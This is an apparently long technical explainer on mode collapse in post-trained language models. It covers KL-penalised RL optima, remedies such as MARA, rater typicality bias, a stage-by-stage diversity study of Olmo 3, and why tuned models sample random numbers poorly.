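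Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does change the target. The optimum becomes βπ₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the example in which A scores 0.1 higher than B and C.

| β | A's share with reverse KL | A's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
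| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.952 |
| 0.001 | over 0.99999 | 0.995 |

Forward KL also concentrates probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how models lose problem-solving strategies in RLVR, proves that with forward KL, the combined share of all strategies except the best is at most β times their combined base probability, divided by the smallest reward gap between them and the best one. In the example, this limit is 5% at β = 0.01.

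GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL does not guarantee variety, but it leaves weaker answers much more probability than reverse KL does. At β = 0.01, B and C together keep nearly 5% of the probability with forward KL and about 0.005% with reverse KL. A sample of 100 answers would include B or C about five times on average with forward KL, and almost certainly not at all with reverse KL.

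### Adjusting the reward to keep every good answer

The formula for the optimum also shows how to avoid the collapse. Two answers end up equally likely if the less likely one under the base model has a reward advantage equal to β times the difference between their log base probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues build this advantage into the reward, in a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA):

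1. Choose a score above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, pick the one with the highest base probability as the anchor.
3. Give every good answer the anchor's reward plus β times the difference between the anchor's log base probability and its own.
4. Leave the rewards of all other answers unchanged, and train as usual.

If A, B and C are equally good, A is the anchor. With β = 0.1, B gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.051, and C gets 0.092. The optimum then gives each answer a probability of one third.

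The researchers first tested this on a task with two equally correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and gave it one point for either number in the right format. In ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model and tested it on creative requests. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

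| Training | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

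MARA scored highest on the second reward model, which was not used in training, and produced the most varied word sequences. It did not restore the variety of meaning that the model had before training. One likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, and many texts can express the same idea. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer, so the advantage of the reverse KL version is within the noise on both.

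MARA produced modest gains in a third test, on a model that designs drug-like molecules. It increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by about 4% at the lower of two quality thresholds and by 11% to 12% at the higher one, but it did not consistently make those molecules more structurally different from one another.

MARA's target may also be just as wrong for some purposes as the one it replaces. Equal probabilities may suit a user who wants many good story ideas, but if the base model's 5:3:2 ratio reflects how often people give each answer, equalising the three destroys that information.

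### How the path of training favours common answers

GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training ends if it reaches its optimum. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) examine how the probabilities change during training, and argue that maximising expected reward is enough by itself to cause a collapse.

A model can learn from an answer only when it samples that answer, so common answers receive more updates. The size of each update depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and advantages a₁ and a₂, the paper proves that ln(p₁/p₂) changes at a rate of p₁a₁ − p₂a₂. The proof assumes that training takes tiny steps and can adjust each answer's logit separately.

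Suppose A and B are correct and score 1, while C is wrong and scores 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and B's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows, although they are equally good. If training follows this equation without a KL penalty, A and B are at about 0.78 and 0.21 when C has fallen to 0.01, and at about 0.90 and 0.10 when C has fallen to 0.001.

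Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If every possible answer scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the right answers' advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the base model's. The paper accepts this, but describes the penalty as merely opposing the collapse.

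Both research groups attribute the concentration to the objective and argue that better exploration of possible answers would not be enough to fix it. They disagree about equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues predict that A and B will keep their 5:3 ratio at the optimum, ending up at 0.625 and 0.375 once C is gone, while Sinha and colleagues predict that A's lead over B will grow.

Both explanations can be right under different conditions. The formula for the optimum applies when there is a KL penalty and training runs long enough to reach its target, while the drift matters more when the penalty is weak or absent, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Think. The test with the numbers 1 and 2 seems to be a case of drift. At the optimum, the model would have kept the base model's ratio between the numbers, but nearly every ordinary run ended with the model producing only one of them. Most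 of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, so some apparently settled on 2. The formula for the optimum can't explain that, but chance differences early in training could, if the drift then amplified them.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of samples in the current batch that give that answer. If A appears eight times in 16 samples and B four times, their rewards of 1 become 2 and 4, so both earn a total of 16. Training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good answers again have equal probability.

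The researchers added this correction to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid solutions. They measured what percentage of the valid solutions the model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
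| Logical rules that fit a set of observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they came on tasks where answers are short and a program can tell when two are the same. On the causal puzzles, the result also varied from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the number of samples per batch and the limit on how much rare answers could be boosted. Free-form writing is harder because if no two stories in a batch are identical, they all have the same frequency, and the correction does nothing unless the trainer can group similar stories.

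### When raters prefer typical text

Both accounts take the reward as given. A third possibility is that raters already favour answers to which the base model assigns high probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and connects it to psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar text and find it more believable. The paper uses this idea to motivate prompting a model for several answers with probabilities.

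Suppose raters add α times the log base probability to the true merit of each answer, so that R(y) = merit(y) + α ln π₀(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

π₀(y) × exp(merit(y)/β) × exp((α/β) ln π₀(y)) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β)

The bias therefore raises the base distribution to the power 1 + α/β before normalisation. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and three equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Unlike the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, this effect is part of the target, so it remains even if training converges perfectly.

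For single-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice exam, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It could explain why a single higher temperature largely restored calibration in the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, although other causes could too.

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The paper took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer with the higher average log probability per token under a base model was more likely to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more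 helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets, one of which GPT-4 had labelled. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of bias because the test did not control for answer quality, and better answers may also be more typical.

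The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't establish how much this sharpens a model. The measured α applies to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is put straight into the formula. Even at β = 0.01, it would be only about 1.57. Some of the measured preference may also reflect real quality, because clear, conventional writing can be more helpful than an equally correct answer in an odd style.

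Collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. The same paper reports that collapse is not guaranteed, and that some models are more varied than their target on some datasets. The formulas describe the training objective, so we can't use them alone to determine how far a particular model has moved.

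### How pooled ratings turn a majority into near-certainty

Raters also disagree, and RLHF can turn a modest majority view into near unanimity. In the usual reward model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If a fraction p of raters prefer A, then d is ln(p/(1 − p)). For an 80/20 split, d is ln 4, or about 1.39.

The 80/20 split can still be recovered from the two rewards, but training distorts it by dividing the gap between them by β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show that the optimum multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum. The paper reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. The table shows the results when the base model gives A and B equal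 probability.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In Bayesian terms, a β of 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. An 80/20 split then produces odds of about a million to one, similar to the odds Jang and colleagues found between GPT-4o's top two options on some tasks. OpenAI has not published the settings it used, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

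Even with β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the base model has no preference of its own. If the base model favours A by 90/10 and raters are evenly split, the optimum is still 90/10. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing KL with other divergences from the same family does not remove it. The bias is probably common for longer answers. In the paper's experiments, Llama-2-7B often assigned vastly different probabilities to two answers sampled from it, perhaps because the answers differed in length.

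Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum match the raters' split exactly. Used alone, the bonus would also reward gibberish, so they apply it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keep a KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the model's output did not become more varied overall. Its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

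Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. One part rewards entropy, and the other rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability. Ordinary RLHF uses β for both, so lowering β to let the model move further from the starting model also weakens the reward for variety. With an entropy weight of 1, the raters' odds of preferring one response to another enter the optimal policy unchanged. In their experiments, the researchers got the best results from a weight between the usual β and 1, because quality began to fall when the weight was too high.

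They suggest that noise in the ratings could explain this fall. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Suppose 80% of raters choose A and 20% choose B. A model that almost always answers A corrects an error if the 20% chose B by mistake, but removes a minority view if they really prefer B. Pooled ratings can't distinguish the two cases because the split is the same in both.

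## Olmo 3: at which training stage variety is lost

Researchers have blamed RLHF, SFT and DPO at different times for the loss of variety in post-trained models. The earliest evidence came from commercial models whose training methods outsiders had to guess. Olmo 3 allows a better test because its developers released a checkpoint from every training stage.

### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus compared davinci, a base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a post-trained version. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the base model gave a wide range of replies. The post-trained model nearly always replied that there was no single answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token.

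Raising the temperature didn't make the replies more varied. At 1.4 they barely changed, and at 1.9 the model began writing nonsense before it wrote a different reply. A temperature of 2.5 worked better for Kadavath and colleagues, but they were rescaling the probabilities of a few answer letters, so nonsense tokens couldn't interfere. Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. The model usually took account of the edit and then returned to almost the same ending, in one case word for word.

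The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. Eleven days later, Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, not RLHF. The training data were human-written examples and model outputs that raters had given top marks.

The episode shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning. Human ratings could still be a cause, since raters had selected some of the outputs that the model learned to imitate.

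*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for a random integer, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four such prompts, the next-token entropy of the base model, davinci, was not consistently higher than that of the post-trained models. On a story prompt where text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave, davinci did the same in six of ten attempts, although these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which would have narrowed any model's output.

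One commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss sameness across a whole text. Janus had passed on an example from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when its researchers accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model's stories always ended up at a wedding party. The events leading to the party could vary, so the entropy of each token might look normal. The 2023 post makes a good case that RLHF isn't the only cause of collapse, but its measurements therefore can't show that RLHF preserves variety. The three models may also have differed in ways that OpenAI never disclosed.

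### Comparing SFT and RLHF directly

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 examples and then with RLHF at β = 0.05. For instruction following, they used a similar pair of models that another group had trained. They sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 1 for each of 500 inputs.

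RLHF models produced substantially less varied outputs for a single input than SFT models did. On some measures, their outputs for different inputs were also more alike. But they handled unfamiliar inputs better, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, so choosing SFT to preserve variety would have meant giving up some quality.

The result is mostly about summarisation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following. One possible reason is that the SFT model for that task was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, so it was already imitating a model trained with RLHF. The study also compared fine-tuned models with each other, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

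O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured each step of a similar pipeline. They separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, a distinction the wedding-party objection also relies on, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Researchers who measure different kinds of variety can therefore attribute its loss to different stages without contradicting each other. By 2025, according to Karouzos and colleagues, researchers had attributed the loss to SFT in reasoning, to DPO in story-writing and to the reward step in creative tasks.

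### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three were successive stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three were successive stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

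The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any reasoning so that they compared only the final answers. They scored variety in four ways:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected for text of that length.
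- **Meaning:** the average distance between answers after a separate model has converted each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Identical answers score 0.
- **Logic:** how often answers contradict rather than imply one another, according to a classifier. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.
- **Effective number of answers:** 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2.

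The effective number uses the same vectors as the meaning score, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
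| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. Variety fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL. SFT caused both the largest loss and the largest gain in the study.

The study tests only one model size and one sampling temperature, 0.6. The low temperature probably exaggerates the losses, because it reduces a minority answer's probability by a larger proportion when that answer is already rare. In a two-way choice, a temperature of 0.6 lowers a 40% probability to 34% and a 5% probability to 0.7%. The same setting can therefore narrow a post-trained model's output much more than a base model's.

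The researchers checked the effect of temperature only on the base model. Its variety of meaning was 11% lower at a temperature of 0.6 than at its recommended setting, which they consider small next to a 62% loss. They would need to run the same check on the post-trained models to find out how much of that loss depends on temperature.

### Why the same stage had different effects

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think's SFT examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two related teachers produce similar answers, so a model that imitates them well will too. This follows from how log loss works, and it explains why a second round of SFT on broader data could restore variety.

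The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's examples also left out the reasoning and included requests to use software tools, and its training started from a different model. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers for one copy and ten for the other.

DPO seems to remove more variety when more is left. It removed little from Think, which had already lost most of its variety. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, Instruct had lost only 9% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT, and DPO then removed another 63%.

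Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern on GSM8K. Instruct still had 82% of the base model's variety after DPO, but only 45% after RL. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe would produce this drop, since a program checks the answers and the training has no KL penalty. Think had only 30% left before RL and lost almost nothing more. The researchers suggest that Think's small average gain in variety across all tasks came from rediscovering answers that earlier stages had suppressed. That is possible, but with only one training run per stage, a change of 4 percentage points could also be chance.

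RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models improved little. They got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The main exception is a version trained longer on code. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the variety of its programs did not fall. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one task.

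### Varied wording and similar content

Averaged over the 15 tasks, the meaning score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording stayed about as varied or became more varied, particularly in longer answers. Part of that increase may be an artefact. Base models often get stuck repeating sentences at low temperatures, as davinci did in the 2023 post, and this repetition lowers their wording scores without making their ideas less varied.

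On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think kept only 22% of the base model's variety in meaning, but its logic score stayed above 1, so its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions are different points of view or inconsistency. Instruct's score fell below 1, which suggests its answers also took more similar positions.

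To test whether reasoning before answering narrows Think's answers, the researchers made the model skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They report that this restored no variety on any task. That is roughly right for most tasks, but their detailed results show that it did restore some variety in summaries.

| Task | Base variety | Think variety | Think variety without reasoning | Think quality | Think quality without reasoning |
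|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |

Quality means accuracy for arithmetic and, for summaries, how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. Without reasoning, variety roughly doubled on all three summary tasks and almost returned to the base model's level on Reddit posts, but the summaries became much worse. Much of the extra variety may come from failed summaries, because Think had never learned to answer without reasoning. On arithmetic, variety stayed the same even though accuracy fell. The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that skipping the reasoning doesn't restore useful variety.

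### Removing wrong answers or losing right ones

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the drop in variety on IFEval remains among correct answers, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. However, their published average scores give different shares, which the table shows for Instruct.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of the drop remaining |
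|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

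In both calculations, nearly all of the loss on IFEval is real narrowing and nearly all of the loss on HumanEval is the removal of errors. The results differ most on MBPP, where the same calculation gives 65% for Think. The researchers may have calculated their 38% over a different set of problems or swapped the two shares, since removing errors accounts for 38% of Instruct's drop in the table. A swap wouldn't explain the differences on the other tasks.

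Another measure in the same study supports the higher figure for MBPP. It scores how much correct programs differ in structure, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On MBPP, the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and only slightly lower for Think, at 0.53. The removal of errors therefore probably explains less of the MBPP loss than the headline figure suggests.

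The HumanEval result is uncertain because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts each, so its variety score for correct programs comes from about 20 problems at most. These are probably the easiest problems, where working programs tend to be similar anyway. If so, the calculation underestimates both how varied the base model's correct programs would be on harder problems and how much that variety narrows.

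Variety among correct answers is useful when a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. On MATH-Algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and Think without its reasoning were both right in about 49% of single attempts, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7.

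Stories have no correct answers to count. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, chose the stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's in just over 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A post-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one story, but the choice is harder for someone who wants 16 different ones. The win rate doesn't help much there, because the judge compared stories in pairs and couldn't penalise a model for writing the same story repeatedly.

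### Post-trained models can also be too varied

A drop in variety is a problem only if it leaves the model less varied than the user wants. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, therefore compares models with a specific target, such as programs written by people. It measures collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the target is a 70/30 split between two answers, its collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that answers 50/50 scores 0.50 and is too varied, while one that answers 99/1 scores 0.98 and is too repetitive.

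The paper shows that SFT on a limited number of examples can cause either error. Let p be the target probabilities and b the model's average error across many training runs. The expected gap in collision probability is then:

variance between runs + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive. Suppose the target is 70/30, and half of the training runs end at 90/10 and half at 50/50. The average matches the target, but the average collision probability is 0.66, higher than the target's 0.58. The last term can be negative. If every run ends at 50/50, the errors are −0.2 and +0.2, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.16. The total is −0.08, so the model is more varied than the target.

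The gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. SFT reduces that divergence when it has enough examples from the target, so it should bring the model's variety closer to the target's, whether the model starts with too much or too little. But a model can match the target's variety and still give each answer with the wrong probability. If the target splits 70/30 between two answers and the model splits 30/70, both have a collision probability of 0.58.

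The researchers tested this on four small post-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model wrote 32 Python programs for each of up to 2,647 problems, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of accepted human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models were too repetitive and the Qwen models too varied compared with the human solutions. The median ratio of model similarity to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 means the model's programs are as similar to each other as the human solutions are. SFT on human solutions moved all four models closer to 1.

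The Qwen models may have appeared too varied partly because some of their programs didn't work. The human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Fine-tuning may therefore have reduced the variety partly by removing errors.

When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on survey answers, the one that started closest to the human level of variety became much too repetitive with a small number of examples and recovered only with more data. A developer who stopped early could easily have concluded that SFT causes variety to collapse.

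These results fit with Olmo 3, where SFT reduced variety when the examples came from two similar teachers and increased it when they came from a broader set. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but the Olmo 3 results suggest this isn't enough if preference training and reinforcement learning follow. After SFT, Instruct had 62% of the base model's variety and Think had 38%, but Instruct finished with slightly less than Think.

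## Asking a model for a random number

The Olmo 3 experiments had no standard for how varied a good set of stories should be. There is a standard when a user asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, because each number should come up 10% of the time. This request is the simplest test of whether a model can sample from a distribution the user specifies, and post-trained models usually fail it.

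Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o several requests for a random choice, repeating each one in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. For a whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin flip, it returned heads in 85%. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common answer became 37, which appeared in 52% of calls.

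Stating the probabilities in the prompt didn't help. When asked for a 70/30 split between A and B, GPT-4o always answered A, and it always answered B when the percentages were swapped. When asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. It avoided 2, 3 and 4, so the instruction did affect its output, but it behaved as if the instruction described a single correct answer.

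### The temperature it would take

The temperature of about 17 that GPT-4o would need for a 70/30 split follows from the gap between its logits. If the logits of A and B differ by g, the odds of A over B at temperature T are exp(g/T). A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, so the required temperature is:

T = g / ln(7/3) = g / 0.847

Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 for this target, which gives a temperature of 17.4. At OpenAI's temperature limit of 2, the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1 in favor of A, and 200 calls would usually produce no B. The gap was only 6.5 without any instruction about percentages, so asking for a 70/30 split greatly increased the odds of A.

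A single temperature fixed the calibration of the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, but none could fix GPT-4o's sampling, because the right value depends on the target distribution. A 50/30/20 split would need a temperature of about 7 to get the ratio of its top two options right, and one of the five-way targets would need at least 56. No temperature can produce a 50/50 split if the two logits differ at all. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures as high as 10, but the samples still failed statistical tests, and the models often stopped giving their answers in the required format.

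### Base models are better samplers, but not good ones

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. The table shows the average TV distance from the target.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
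| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models are imperfect samplers too. With 200 draws per target, a perfect sampler would average a distance of about 0.04 by chance alone, but all three base models missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Tuning didn't make every result worse. On the 70/30 split, it reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

In OLMo-2, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, the average distance rose at every stage: 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. More training alone doesn't cause this rise. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model pretrained on trillions more tokens, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in that comparison.

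The prompts gave the base models three worked examples and the tuned models none, which weakens these comparisons. The researchers therefore ran another test with the same prompt throughout. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added different fractions of the difference to the base model's weights.

| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to instruct |
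|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

This is the best evidence in the study that post-training itself causes the problem. Qwen's average probability for its most likely answer rose from 59% with no update to 85% with the full update and 95% with 1.25 times the update, which looks like further sharpening rather than damage from adding too much. The tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 with the shared prompt and 0.540 in its usual chat format, so the difference in prompts probably accounts for about a quarter of its original gap.

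Sampling always leaves some noise, so Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities directly. The probability of each number is the probability of its tokens multiplied by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the probability of 1 would include every answer that starts with 1, such as 17. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had a total variation distance from uniform of 0.135. The tuned version put almost all its probability on 17, which raised the distance to 0.966.

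In Ansari's tests, post-training strengthened one bias that the base models already had and added another. The base models picked the first and last numbers in the range only 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between, and the tuned models almost never picked them. The base models picked multiples of 10 about as often as they should, but the tuned models largely avoided them.

### Predictable players lose games

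In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. When asked for a number from 0 to 10, the base model chose 7 most often, but by a modest margin. All four post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. Of these four, the version with only SFT had the closest to a uniform distribution.

The researchers then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to the model's most likely move. In rock paper scissors, a perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. In hide and seek, where the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one, a random player would usually escape. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter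 models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's instruct version | −50 | −38 |

Few real opponents can see a model's probabilities, but they can often learn its biases by watching its choices. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker facing a guard that did this would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never inspected one particular server, so an attacker who noticed this and targeted that server would succeed 99.9% of the time.

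### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of getting GPT-4o to sample one answer per call and two ways of getting it to write out the whole distribution in a single call. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five targets.

| Request | TV distance |
|---|---|
| One answer, plain request | 0.52 |
| One answer, after a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
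| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, using a sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| One answer, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| A probability for each option | 0.03 |

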